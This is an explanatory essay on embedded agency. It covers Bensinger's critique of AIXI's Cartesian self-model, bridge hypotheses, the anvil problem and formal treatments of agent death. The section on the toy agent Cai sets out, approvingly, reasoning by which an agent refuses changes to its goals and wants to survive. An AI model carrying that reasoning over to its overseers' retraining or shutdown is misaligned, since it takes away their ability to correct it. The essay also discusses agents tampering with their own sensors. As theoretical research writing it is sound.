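# Why robust agents need accurate models of their own hardware and of changes to themselves

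## The claim and the model of agents it criticises

An agent, in decision theory and artificial intelligence, is a system that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its self-model is the part of its beliefs that describes the agent itself: its body, its computation and how either can change. People have rough self-models. They can imagine a pill that would wipe their memories, and they would hesitate to swallow it. The best-known mathematical theory of an ideal agent does not include this kind of reasoning. It places the agent outside the world that the agent learns about. The theory grew out of Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, which Marcus Hutter extended to action around 2000.

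In 2014, Rob Bensinger argued on the forum LessWrong that this placement is a mistake with practical consequences. He claimed that an agent needs more than skill at predicting sensory input to be robust across many environments and self-modifications. It must also be able to form accurate beliefs about the world it actually inhabits, including its own "physical underpinnings".

Bensinger didn't formally define these terms, but his examples make their meanings fairly clear. A robust agent continues to serve its goals in situations its programmers didn't foresee. If it can work out that falling into a volcano would destroy it, its programmers don't have to list volcanoes as things to avoid. Self-modification is any change, intended or not, that the agent's own actions cause in how it will make future choices. The agent's physical underpinnings are the hardware that it uses to sense, remember,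 reason and move, and that stores its goals. Its beliefs about this hardware can be accurate without being complete. For example, it could know that its decisions drive the motor on its right side without knowing how every circuit in between works.

The claim that predicting percepts is not enough rests on an analysis of a particular model of agents, and it can be checked against that model's mathematics. The further claim, that an agent which understands its own hardware would cope better with novelty, has less rigorous support, and Bensinger himself described the case for it as still highly informal.

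### Alice and Everett

The criticised model is the cybernetic agent model, in which agent and environment are separate and affect each other only by exchanging actions and percepts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes this exchange as a series of cycles. In cycle $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, consisting of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, $a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A policy is a rule that maps the history to the next action.

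Hutter represents the agent and its environment as Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes by following a fixed program. Each machine reads as input what the other writes on its output tape. Each also has a work tape for its own calculations, and Hutter specifies that these work tapes are "mutually inaccessible".

Bensinger gave the machines names. Alice is the agent, Everett is everything else that matters to her success, and they trade single bits. Suppose Alice considers four hypotheses about how Everett responds and starts by giving each of them a probability of 25%:

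| Hypothesis | Reply if Alice sends 0 | Reply if Alice sends 1 | Probability at the start | Probability after Alice sends 1 and receives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett always sends 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Everett always sends 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Everett copies Alice | 0 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Everett inverts Alice's bit | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0 |

Alice sends 1 and receives 1. Two hypotheses are incompatible with that reply, so their probability falls to 0. On each of the others the reply was certain, and Bayes' rule gives each of them

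$$\frac{1\times 0.25}{0.25+0.25}=0.5.$$

If Alice's goal is to receive 1s, she will now send 1 forever. The two remaining hypotheses are that Everett copies her and that Everett always sends 1. Under both, sending 1 gets a 1 back, while sending 0 gets a 1 only if Everett always sends 1. She has no reason to experiment further, because learning which hypothesis is true would not change what she should do.

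With more hypotheses, Alice can do well against more kinds of Everett. Theorists who follow Solomonoff see the whole design problem as finding the program for Alice that performs best against the widest possible range of Everetts.

### What no hypothesis about Everett can cover

In a variant of the story, Everett still copies Alice's bits, but whenever he receives a 1 he also overwrites the probabilities on her work tape. Each hypothesis in the table is a function from what Alice sends to what she receives next, so none of them distinguishes this tampering from harmless copying. Alice therefore cannot assign tampering any probability, even a low one.

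Experience will not help Alice, because Bayesian updating only moves probability around among the hypotheses she already has. Adding more hypotheses of the same kind will not help either, because every program for Everett, however elaborate, is a function from Alice's past outputs to her next input. Once Everett has scrambled her tape, her later outputs will differ from the ones her policy would have chosen, and none of her hypotheses allows for that.

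Smashing Alice is a more drastic case of the same thing. The closest she can come to representing it is the hypothesis that she will receive 0s for ever after a certain output. Under that hypothesis, she still goes on reading, calculating and sending. Bensinger pointed out that a volcano does not harm a robot by feeding unhelpful bits to its sensors.

A natural reply is that Alice could learn about herself by studying a robot with circuits just like hers, since Everett's program could simulate an entire physical world containing such a robot. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) considers a version of this reply in which a scanner sweeps over the agent's own transistors and reports the state of each as a 0 or a 1. The agent would become very good at predicting the scanner's reports, but it would still have no hypothesis in which its next decision depends on those transistors.

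Hutter is apparently less worried. According to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed the matter with him, Hutter expects an agent to form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, as a person sees their own hand while writing. The commenter added that this model might leave out the hardware that produces and stores the agent's action bits. This would be a large omission, because all the agent's later choices depend on that hardware.

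An agent that views its body from outside could still take many ordinary precautions. Hutter observed in 2003 that a robot rewarded for its work has a reason to maintain its hardware, because malfunctions reduce its reward. But he also noted that the battery can run flat before the robot has learned that it needs charging.

### Solomonoff induction, AIXI and AIXItl

Alice is a toy example with only four hypotheses. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, works the same way but has a vastly larger hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds to which an agent can give nonzero probability. AIXI's class contains every environment a computer program could generate, including those that behave randomly according to a computable rule.

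An agent with so many hypotheses needs a principled way to weight them, and AIXI takes its weights from Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. Imagine feeding random coin flips into a universal Turing machine $U$, one that can run any program. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string $x$ is the chance that the machine's output begins with $x$:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

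The sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output starts with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. This formalises the old advice to prefer simple explanations. As data arrive, the predictor discards programs whose output doesn't match and relies on the rest. Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, so the probabilities can add up to less than 1. This kind of generalised distribution is called a semimeasure.

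Suppose the data come from a computable probability distribution $\mu$ that the predictor does not know. Solomonoff proved that the method's expected squared prediction errors, summed over all time, stay below a bound proportional to the length of the shortest program for $\mu$, up to an additive constant. Because this sum is finite, the expected squared error must approach zero as the number of predictions grows.

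AIXI adds actions and rewards. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice in cycle $k$ of a life of $m$ cycles as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every environment program $q$ that would produce the given percepts in response to the actions $a_1\dots a_m$, and gives simpler programs more weight. The square bracket contains the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do and pick the best action at every step. Many versions discount the rewards, so later rewards count for less and the total stays finite over an endless future. An agent's value function is the formula it uses to score a policy in this way, usually as expected discounted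 reward.

Bensinger's complaint follows from this expression. Each program $q$ takes the actions as given inputs and outputs only percepts. Every later cycle also has its own "max", so the calculation assumes that AIXI will still be running in cycle $m$, with its record of the history intact, and will choose the best action available. If an action in cycle 5 would melt the processor, the formula has no way to represent that.

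Hutter does not dispute the description. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist whose policy is "not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is simulating the player. The remaining disagreement is about how much harm this dualism does and what should replace it.

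AIXI also cannot form hypotheses about itself, because no program can compute it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) argues that when two AIXIs share a world, each faces an environment outside its hypothesis class, so the theorems that assume the true environment lies inside that class no longer apply.

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Before its first action, it searches through all proofs up to a certain length for programs that provably never overstate the reward they can expect. In each cycle, it runs all the programs that passed and takes the action of the one that reports the highest expected reward. The work per cycle grows in proportion to $t\cdot 2^l$, which is infeasible for any interesting $l$. But a large enough universe could contain an AIXItl, and *The Problem with AIXI*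 stresses that it would be a physical object there. Its surroundings would affect it in ways it did not perceive, and its operation would have side effects on itself. It could not run a copy of itself to discover these effects, because it needs far more than $t$ steps per cycle and each of its programs gets only $t$.

### Cartesian and naturalized agents

Bensinger took the label "Cartesian" from René Descartes, who held that mind and body interact but that the mind could exist without the body. A Cartesian agent can model itself only as the cybernetic agent model depicts it, separate from the physical world, whereas a naturalized agent can model itself as a physical process within the world it predicts.

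Bensinger moved from one picture to the other in stages. He first let Everett read Alice's bit and then do anything, including damage her work tape. He then put Alice inside Everett, as a subsystem that runs under the same laws as the rest of Everett. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this last arrangement by treating the environment as a computation rich enough to simulate any algorithm, and the agent as one of the algorithms it simulates.

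An agent can model everything as part of one world and still distinguish between different sorts of things. Bensinger warns against the mistake made by TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976 that treated gravity as a character. In one story, an ant fell into a river. Gravity had pulled the ant in, so under the program's rules gravity was in the river too, and it drowned because it could not swim and had no friends to rescue it. A naturalized agent would still distinguish its data from its hypotheses about the world, and would connect the two with bridge hypotheses about which physical states correspond to which of its perceptions, thoughts or decisions.

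Such an agent would not need a sharp boundary between itself and its environment. Bensinger regards that boundary as pragmatic, often fuzzy and liable to move. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further, arguing that whether a system such as a thermostat is an agent at all depends on a choice of reference frame, which includes where one drans its boundary and what one takes its goal to be. Neither view makes the Cartesian model adequate, because the hardware inside the boundary can overheat wherever the boundary is drawn.

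Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. They use AIXI as their model of Alexei. An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. Demski and Garrabrant sort the resulting difficulties into four connected problems: decision theory (how to choose when one's choice is just another fact about the world), embedded world-models (how to model a world too big to fit in the model), robust delegation (how to create a more capable successor that keeps to one's goals), and subsystem alignment (how to stop one's own parts from working against the whole). Bensinger's narrower claim belongs mainly with world-models and delegation, and has little to do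 with how to choose. But Demski and Garrabrant's point about size limits it, because an agent that cannot hold a full model of its world will also have to rely on a partial model of itself.

### Damage, accidents and deliberate changes

A self-model can fail to cover several kinds of change, and each requires something different from a replacement model. The simplest is damage from outside, such as heat flipping bits in the agent's memory or an anvil landing on its processor (the standard example, which gives "the anvil problem" its name). To account for such damage, the agent needs hypotheses under which events in the world can degrade or end its computation.

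An agent can accidentally change itself through its own actions. One reader of Bensinger's essay imagined a Cartesian agent that wants more computing power, notices a lot of it within easy reach, and starts to reprogram the computer it runs on. This agent might know every circuit of that computer and still destroy itself, because it lacks the belief that the computer produces its later choices. The accident counts as self-modification because the agent caused it, and also as damage if the agent works worse afterwards or stops.

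Deliberate changes are harder. Suppose the agent can install a faster planning routine or alter its own goals. AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will take the best possible action in every future cycle. In this calculation, a different planner cannot make AIXI's later choices better or worse, so the change matters only through the percepts that follow it. To judge such a change properly, an agent would have to predict how its altered self would choose and whether those choices would serve its current goals.

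## What a self-model must say about the agent's hardware

An agent can't predict how damage or an upgrade will affect its choices unless it connects those choices to particular pieces of hardware. A detailed diagram of the hardware isn't enough to make this connection, just as someone could study scans of a brain for years without realising that it was their own. Bensinger proposes that the agent make the connection using bridge hypotheses, which it revises in light of evidence like its other beliefs.

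### Cai and the coloured tiles

*Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) introduces the idea with a toy agent, Cai, that receives colours four at a time and tries to predict the next four. So far it has received CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta.

Cai supposes that it is a black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid. Every tile is white, black or grey, and tiles change shade according to fixed rules that depend only on their neighbours. Cai also supposes that the four colours show the tiles below it, to its left, above it and to its right, in that order. The third reading then needs explaining, because the tile above Cai looks cyan there and yellow in the other three. Bensinger offers two explanations:

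| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| How shades appear to Cai | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile above Cai looks cyan |
| How tiles change | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but in some arrangements white turns black or black turns white | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes |
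| Why the tile above looked cyan | It had turned black | It was grey |

Both hypotheses fit the readings so far, but they predict different colours later. Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge and Hypothesis B has the simpler physics, so Cai can't choose between them by simplicity until it knows how to weigh one kind of simplicity against the other.

Cai can go wrong by putting too much weight on either a simple world or simple bridges between the world and its experience. If bridges can be arbitrarily complicated, Cai can believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. If bridges must be extremely simple, Cai will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own perceptions.

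Programmers might try to avoid the problem by giving Cai a bridge rule that it can never revise. Bensinger objects that the programmers don't know for certain how the agent's perceptions arise from its hardware, and that preventing the agent from revising their rule won't make it correct. A fixed rule is especially risky if the hardware may change. Even an AI that examined its own transistors under a microscope and found that each had a positive or negative voltage would need a hypothesis about which voltage represented a 1 in its calculations.

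### From a broken sensor to fewer grey tiles

Cai could have all these beliefs and still be a Cartesian agent. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) illustrates this by recoding the colours as bits (cyan as 01, magenta as 10, yellow as 11) and treating the surrounding tiles as Everett's work tape. Cai is then Alice with a more elaborate theory of Everett. It might expect to keep seeing colours even if every tile of its own brain changed state.

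Bensinger therefore gives Cai a body with parts. It now occupies a three-by-three block of tiles in a larger grid, with a sensor in the middle of its left side and a motor on its right. He also gives it a goal, which is to turn as much of the grid grey as possible. Cai can then reason as follows:

1. Its perceptions correspond to the state of its left tile, and its decisions correspond to what its motor tile does.
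2. Its decisions depend on its perceptions somehow. Cai can treat the process in between as a black box.
3. If the left tile broke, its decisions would rest on beliefs that no longer matched its surroundings.
4. Badly informed decisions would leave fewer tiles grey.
5. It wants more grey tiles, so it should protect the left tile.

Cai starts with a pair of bridge hypotheses. Ordinary reasoning about causes, together with the goal Cai already had, then gives it a reason to keep its sensor working, so nobody had to give it a separate desire to do so. The same reasoning gives it a reason to protect its motor.

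Cai might later learn that another part of its brain holds its goal. Suppose it finds a pill that would alter this part and make Cai want white tiles. If Cai swallowed the pill, it would start making white tiles, perhaps very competently. That outcome is bad by its present goal, so it doesn't take the pill. Cai reasons similarly about the part that holds its beliefs. If it learns that agents like itself stop achieving anything once they adopt absurd prior probabilities, it won't adopt such priors.

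Cai wants to survive for the same reason. It believes that it is better than chance at producing grey tiles. If it came to believe the opposite, it would no longer have this reason to survive.

The sensor is the easiest part of the example to explain, but it is the weakest evidence for Bensinger's claim because Hutter's AIXI can also have a reason to protect its camera. AIXI's hypothesis class includes environments that return the same blank image forever after some action. Its formula chooses each later action based on earlier percepts, so losing useful images can lower its expected reward. The goal and belief parts of the example are harder for AIXI, because the formula assumes that every later choice will be the best one by AIXI's present standard.

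A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* raised a related doubt. If AIXI held a magnifying glass in front of its camera at the right distance, it would see the world upside down and soon learn that the lens flips the image. The commenter asked how a hypothesis about the agent's own retina differs from one about a lens, and where the "self" appears in a bridge hypothesis. There may be no important difference if the hypothesis concerns only incoming images. But a change to the agent's brain, unlike a lens, can alter what the agent wants or how it weighs evidence.

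### How much Cai has to know

Cai needs a rough map of its body for its reasoning, covering what each part does and what tends to happen when that part fails. It doesn't need a complete self-description, which no agent could hold because the description would have to include itself. Even a rough map shows that the top and bottom of Cai's body have no sensors or motors, so the world can affect it there without first producing a percept. The cybernetic agent model leaves this out.

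A rough self-model is more useful for avoiding damage than for planning improvements. If Cai knows where its goal is stored, it has a reason to keep strange chemicals away from that part, but it can't tell from this whether a particular rewiring would make it plan faster. Bensinger also imagines a modification that would make Cai experience its surroundings as smells instead of colours. To predict that, Cai would need far more detailed bridge hypotheses, and he expects realistic ones to be very complicated.

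Bensinger expects Cai's reasoning to carry over to dangers its programmers never listed, because none of the five steps is specific to one danger. Cai can treat heat, acid and a strong magnet alike once it predicts that each would ruin its goal unit. Programmers of a Cartesian agent would have to work out in advance which percepts come before each danger, then build in or train an aversion to those percepts.

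An agent that sees itself as one physical mind among others can also learn from what happens to the others. *The Problem with AIXI* uses the example of a hallucinogen that Bensinger has never taken. He could study what it does to mice, other people or simulated brains. Because he thinks his brain is like theirs, he could use the bridge hypotheses he accepts for himself to infer what they experience, and then what he would experience. AIXI could predict the same brains just as accurately, but Bensinger argues that it would not conclude that the drug would have a similar effect on AIXI.

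All this depends on Cai getting its bridges right. If it wrongly believed that its goal was stored in its top tile, it would guard that tile and neglect the one that stored the goal. Cai exists only in diagrams and its performance has never been measured, so the case for generalization rests on how plausible each step is.

### Would a sensor inside the agent be enough?

*The Problem with AIXI* is mostly a mock dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI whose views may differ from Hutter's. Xia proposes the transistor scanner described earlier because she thinks AIXI lacks only data about itself. She argues that Hutter's equations don't limit what engineers can feed into the observation channel, so they could let AIXI observe its own circuits until it understood them.

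Bensinger had already accepted part of this in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*. He counts readings of an agent's own memory use as proper evidence, because the agent can infer from them that the universe contains a version of it with at least that much memory. Cai would also benefit from a memory-use sensor.

AIXI could learn to predict the scanner's readings without taking into account how changes to its hardware would affect its later actions. Suppose one transistor stores AIXI's record that the left-hand door leads to a reward, and a magnet is about to wipe that transistor. After enough scanning, AIXI could correctly predict that the scanner will report a 0 there instead of a 1. But the formula computes each later action from the full history, which still contains the record about the door. AIXI would therefore predict the 0 and still plan to walk through the left-hand door. More scanning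 would make it more certain of the 0 but would not change how it plans.

A commenter tried to defend AIXI by imagining a computer labelled BRAIN, whose outputs always match AIXI's. AIXI could make a trivial change to BRAIN at a harmless moment, watch what happened, and conclude that its actions affect the world only through this machine. Bensinger agreed that the scenario was reasonable, but replied that AIXI would still regard BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, and would experiment on it less carefully than on something it took to be itself. The commenter answered that an agent has enough reason to be careful with a tool if losing it means losing all influence on the world.

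The commenter seems right about that, because AIXI's hypothesis class includes environments in which its actions stop having any effect. AIXI can therefore learn from sensor data to look after the equipment that carries out its decisions. Damage to the equipment that makes the decisions is the harder case.

### Are the right programs already there?

Xia next argues that any naturalized agent people could build would be computable, so AIXI's hypothesis class is large enough to include a program that performs the same computations.

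Bensinger first replies that the uncomputable AIXI is missing from its own hypothesis class. AIXItl is missing from its class too, because it is longer than its limit of $l$ bits. Xia answers that mathematicians reason about uncomputable objects all the time, and that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one. Her answer is persuasive, particularly since Cai's reasoning needs only a partial self-model.

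One commenter described a kind of program AIXI could use, which simulates a world containing a subroutine called AGENT. AIXI's actions control the body up to a certain point, after which the program ignores them and AGENT takes control. If AIXI's last effective action was to drop an anvil on AGENT, the program returns low rewards from then on. This program is computable, so AIXI gives it some probability. It represents a body that no longer responds to AIXI's actions rather than a change in AIXI's own choices, but the effect on expected reward can be the same. The claim that AIXI has no hypothesis for this kind of damage therefore needs qualifying.

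Having a hypothesis isn't enough, though, if the agent gives it almost no weight. Take a program $q_1$ in which damage to AGENT matters and a program $q_2$ in which it doesn't, and suppose that both reproduce the whole history $h$ so far. AIXI's relative confidence in them is

$$\frac{P(q_1\mid h)}{P(q_2\mid h)}=2^{\ell(q_2)-\ell(q_1)}.$$

If $q_2$ is 20 bits shorter, AIXI considers it about a million times as probable. That ratio doesn't change until the programs predict different percepts, which may not happen until the damage is done.

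The dispute is then about which program is shorter. Bensinger argues that for every program with a realistic account of AIXI's hardware, there is a simpler one that fits the past equally well but makes unrealistic predictions about a radical change. One commenter's intuition was that the realistic program would be shorter, because a program in which AIXI carries on unharmed needs extra code to exempt the part of the universe that runs AIXI from physics. Someone else pointed out that every program AIXI takes seriously must already single out that part, because AIXI's percepts come from there and its actions go there. The first commenter replied that an agent can learn where its percepts come from, whereas the exemption from physics is false. None of them calculated program lengths, so the exchange doesn't settle the question.

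In his replies, Bensinger stated the objection to AIXI more carefully by distinguishing physical hypotheses, about what the world is like, from indexical ones, about where in the world you are. AIXI can consider every computable physical hypothesis, including the AGENT program, which describes a machine and what happens to it. But AIXI has no built-in way to express that it is that machine. Bensinger also conceded that AIXI's class includes programs that would yield good advice about itself, and said the problem is their low prior probability.

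This concession separates three easily confused faults. An agent that merely lacks data can recover by observing more. If it lacks the relevant hypothesis, no observation will help. An agent that has the hypothesis but weights it badly can recover only if the evidence arrives in time. The inner sensor addresses the lack of data. The argument from computability shows that AIXI has more of the relevant hypotheses than Bensinger first suggested, but not that it weights them sensibly.

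### Giving the agent goals about the world

Another commenter blamed AIXI's goal rather than its beliefs. AIXI maximizes reward, which is a percept. The commenter argued that if its utility function applied to a model of the world instead, the agent could find itself in that model and would no longer have the self-modelling problem.

A second commenter pointed to a paper that develops such utility functions. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent score a history in two steps. It first finds the program that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations, and then scores what that program implies about the world:

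$$q_0=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q),\qquad u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

Here $\rho(q)$ is the prior probability of program $q$, and $z$ is a possible history of the chosen program's internal states, including things the agent can't currently observe. If Cai worked this way, its utility could be the share of tiles that are grey. Suppose its model gives a 70% chance that 60% of the tiles are grey and a 30% chance that 20% are. Its utility is then $0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.2=0.48$, whatever colours its sensor shows.

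Hibbard designed his agent to avoid self-delusion, in which an agent tampers with its own observations to make them look as good as possible. An agent that wanted to see magenta could put a magenta filter over its sensor and be satisfied. Hibbard's agent would include the filter in its model and would gain nothing from it. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their actual welfare.

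Cai protects its goal unit because it cares how many grey tiles there will be, including those it will never see. An agent that understood its hardware perfectly but cared only about its percepts could use that understanding to tamper with its sensor.

But Hibbard keeps the standard exchange of actions and observations, and the value of a future still includes a maximum over the agent's actions at every later step. His equations therefore assume, as AIXI's do, that the agent will keep choosing well. Bensinger made a similar point in reply to readers of *Bridge Collapse*. He agreed that one could build a Cartesian agent that wants real paperclips, but worried that it might regard hacking its own camera as a godlike way of editing reality, because it wouldn't understand that the camera only feeds its percepts.

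The new utility function also doesn't identify which part of the model represents the agent. Hibbard's agent has to learn its model, so its designers can't refer directly to objects in it when they write the goal. Instead, they write specifications, such as a person's name, address and photograph, and the agent looks for a match in the model. To find itself, the agent would need a specification of its own hardware and a bridge hypothesis relating that hardware to its computation. Hibbard acknowledges that his method needs such prior assumptions and won't work in arbitrary environments. He supports it with two examples but no general proof that agents of this kind avoid self-delusion.

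### What a theory of bridges still lacks

Bensinger wrote in 2014 that even formalizing how bridge hypotheses should work in principle was an open problem. A definition would have to specify what counts as a physical world, what counts as a state of the agent's computation, and which pairings between the two are allowed. The apricot universe shows that with no limit on the pairings, almost any object could count as the agent's brain.

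The theory also needs a prior to set how Cai should weigh a simple bridge against simple physics. One obvious candidate adds their lengths in bits and halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit. Suppose Hypothesis A takes 10 bits for the bridge and 60 for the physics, while Hypothesis B takes 25 and 40. B is then 5 bits shorter, so Cai should favour it by 32 to 1. But if a different code needed 40 bits for B's bridge, A would be 10 bits shorter and Cai should favour A by 1,024 to 1. These invented figures show how much the prior depends on the code, and a few colour readings wouldn't settle which code to use.

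In the dialogue, Xia objects that nobody has shown mathematically that a prior over simple worlds and simple bridges does better than Solomonoff's, and that the proposed prior's flaws may be hidden only because it is so vague. Bensinger calls this worry completely reasonable, but he expects that some improvement is possible because people don't routinely drop anvils on their own heads. A commenter replies that his children would have done something like that long ago if their parents hadn't been watching. Bensinger accepts that understanding oneself as a physical thing may be necessary for handling such dangers but isn't sufficient, and that an agent also needs plenty of representative data.

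Researchers also disagree about how many kinds of world the prior should include. Readers of *Bridge Collapse* argued for a very broad range, because an agent can recover from giving a strange idea slightly too much probability, but not from giving a true one zero probability. Bensinger replied that people have to be able to check the prior before they rely on it, and that the usual measure of simplicity, program length, applies only to computable worlds. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she explained in a 2022 interview on episode 14 of the podcast AXRP, is a later attempt at a formal theory, but researchers have not agreed on a definition of a bridge hypothesis or on a prior over bridge hypotheses.

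## What goes wrong when the self-model leaves out damage and destruction

An agent that gives almost no weight to its own destruction has little reason to avoid a fatal action unless something else deters it, such as rewards that fall as it approaches the danger.

### The anvil

Suppose a robot that approximates AIXI has spent its whole life in a laboratory, and an anvil now hangs above its processor on a rope that it can cut. To decide whether to cut the rope, the robot runs forward each program that has reproduced its history so far, once with "cut" as the next action and once with "leave alone". After "cut", most of the programs with non-negligible weight output another percept, because they have output one after every previous action. The robot then works out its best action for each following cycle, as AIXI's formula requires, even though the anvil would have destroyed the processor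 needed to choose those actions.

*The Problem with AIXI* offers guesses about what such a robot would expect to perceive after the impact. If it has only ever seen the lab, it will probably expect to go on seeing the lab. If it has studied its camera, it might expect a clearer view once the lens is gone, and if it has studied its hardware, it might expect to move more freely without a heavy body. Bensinger didn't derive these guesses from the formula, and he admits the answer is hard to give because it depends on the robot's history.

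An agent can normally learn from a bad prediction, but not from one that destroys it. Hutter replies that AIXI would learn to avoid anvils beforehand. Solomonoff's theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it limits a predictor's total expected error but not when the errors occur, and a single error about the anvil is enough to destroy the agent. *The Problem with AIXI* points out that programmers can't correct the agent by punishing it after it has destroyed itself.

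If breaking one motor makes the robot's actions less effective, the robot might infer that breaking everything would be worse. Bensinger doubts that it would, and compares it to people who accept that a brain injury impairs the mind but believe that death releases it. The robot could likewise expect to influence the world by some other route once its body was gone. The comparison shows that such a belief is consistent with the evidence, but not that AIXI would hold it. A program in which each broken part reduces the robot's influence, and the last one ends it, is also fairly simple.

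Curiosity makes things worse. AIXI will sometimes give up reward now to test a hypothesis, because it can use what it learns in later cycles. Bensinger's example is a robot at the top of a cliff that suspects there is a large reward at the bottom. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step where it is, and discounts each later step by a further factor of 0.9. Staying put is then worth

$$0.5+0.9\times0.5+0.9^2\times0.5+\dots=\frac{0.5}{1-0.9}=5.$$

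The robot gives probability $p$ to the hypothesis that the reward at the bottom is 1 per step, which would be worth 10. If the hypothesis is false, it expects to lose one step's reward and then go back to receiving 0.5 per step, which is worth $0.9\times5=4.5$. It therefore jumps if $10p+4.5(1-p)>5$, or when $p$ exceeds about 9%. An agent that expected a failed jump to end its rewards would jump only if $10p>5$, or when $p$ exceeds 50%. The figures are invented, but the gap has a general cause, because an agent that expects to survive every experiment expects to lose only the reward it misses while the experiment lasts.

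### Giving the agent a hypothesis of death

The obvious fix is to make the agent account for the possibility of its own death. A finite planning horizon doesn't do this. AIXI can ignore all rewards after cycle $m$, which is a little like expecting to die then, but the programmer fixes $m$ in advance, and a falling anvil could destroy the agent sooner.

Xia, the fictional defender of AIXI in *The Problem with AIXI*, suggests deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after a reliable sign of imminent death. Bensinger replies that someone would have to specify those signs as percepts, which could mean listing every pattern of camera pixels that might precede a fatal accident. Her oddest proposal is to start the agent's life in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body breaks. Bensinger objects that a false belief frightening enough to stop the agent from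 testing it would probably distort its other beliefs. If the agent did test the belief, it would stop being afraid.

Xia's better proposal adds a third symbol to the agent's input. The symbols 0 and 1 keep their usual roles, 2 means DEATH, and the designers delete any hypothesis in which something other than a 2 follows a 2. Alternatively, they could allow programs that halt, with halting representing the end of the agent's experience. Both changes are easy to define exactly.

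Bensinger argues that the agent would still find death too improbable. Suppose it has seen a long string of 0s and 1s and never a 2. For every program that prints this string and then prints 2s forever, he argues, at least one simpler program prints the same string and continues with 0s and 1s. The rule about death takes extra bits, and no observation the agent makes before the anvil lands can offset them.

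Xia points out that Solomonoff induction can predict things that are absent from its past data. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, one of the leading candidates is a program that prints 2 and then 0 forever. Bensinger accepts this, but he expects the agent's history before a fatal jump to be messier, with a long record of rewards that rose and fell and punishments that always ended. The simplest continuation of that record is more of the same. The agent is even less likely to predict a special symbol for death, which Bensinger compares to predicting that the next item in a list of numbers will be PINEAPPLE. He also argues that someone who has hurt themselves in several implausible ways while making toast would hardly conclude that the universe will cease to exist if they try again.

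An agent might learn about its own destruction by watching other agents be destroyed. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* imagined several AIXItl machines in a room with mirrors and with cables that let each read the others' percepts. After some years they might notice that they all work the same way. If someone then dropped an anvil on one of them, the rest would read garbage from it and might decide to stay away from anvils. Another commenter had already objected that a twin's destruction doesn't end the observer's own input, so the observer just receives one more percept. The accident teaches the observer what anvils do to machines, but to predict that its own input would fail in the same way, it needs a program that treats its input like everyone else's. Neither commenter worked out how long that program would be.

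Halting programs have another defect, which giving them more weight wouldn't fix. Bensinger argued in the same discussion that a halting program describes everything ending, rather than a world that continues without AIXI. The difference would matter to Cai, the toy agent that wants as many grey tiles as possible, because Cai's destruction might leave most of the grid grey or turn it all white. A statistician disagreed, arguing that AIXI's programs model the whole universe and only their output concerns the agent. That seems right, since a program could keep computing the tiles after its last output. But AIXI's reward is part of that output, so AIXI would have no reason to care what happens to the tiles afterward.

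### Death as missing probability

AIXI may not need a new symbol, because its prior is a semimeasure, whose probabilities can fall short of 1 when programs stop printing percepts. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose to read the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. For an environment model $\nu$, a history $h$ and a next action $a$, the chance of death at the next step is

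$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a),$$

where the sum runs over all possible next percepts $e$. If a model gives probability 0.7 to seeing the lab, 0.2 to seeing darkness and nothing to any other percept, the chance of death is 0.1. Death here means that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. The lack of a percept is enough to stop the actions, because a policy chooses each action from a history that ends in a percept.

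For an agent that maximizes value, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a permanent state in which every reward is 0. To prove it, Martin and colleagues add a death percept to the model, assign it the missing probability so that the probabilities sum to 1, and make it repeat forever once it occurs. Every policy keeps the same value, because the new terms are all multiplied by a reward of 0. The agent therefore acts as if it expected a reward of 0 forever after death, although nobody has explicitly described death to it.

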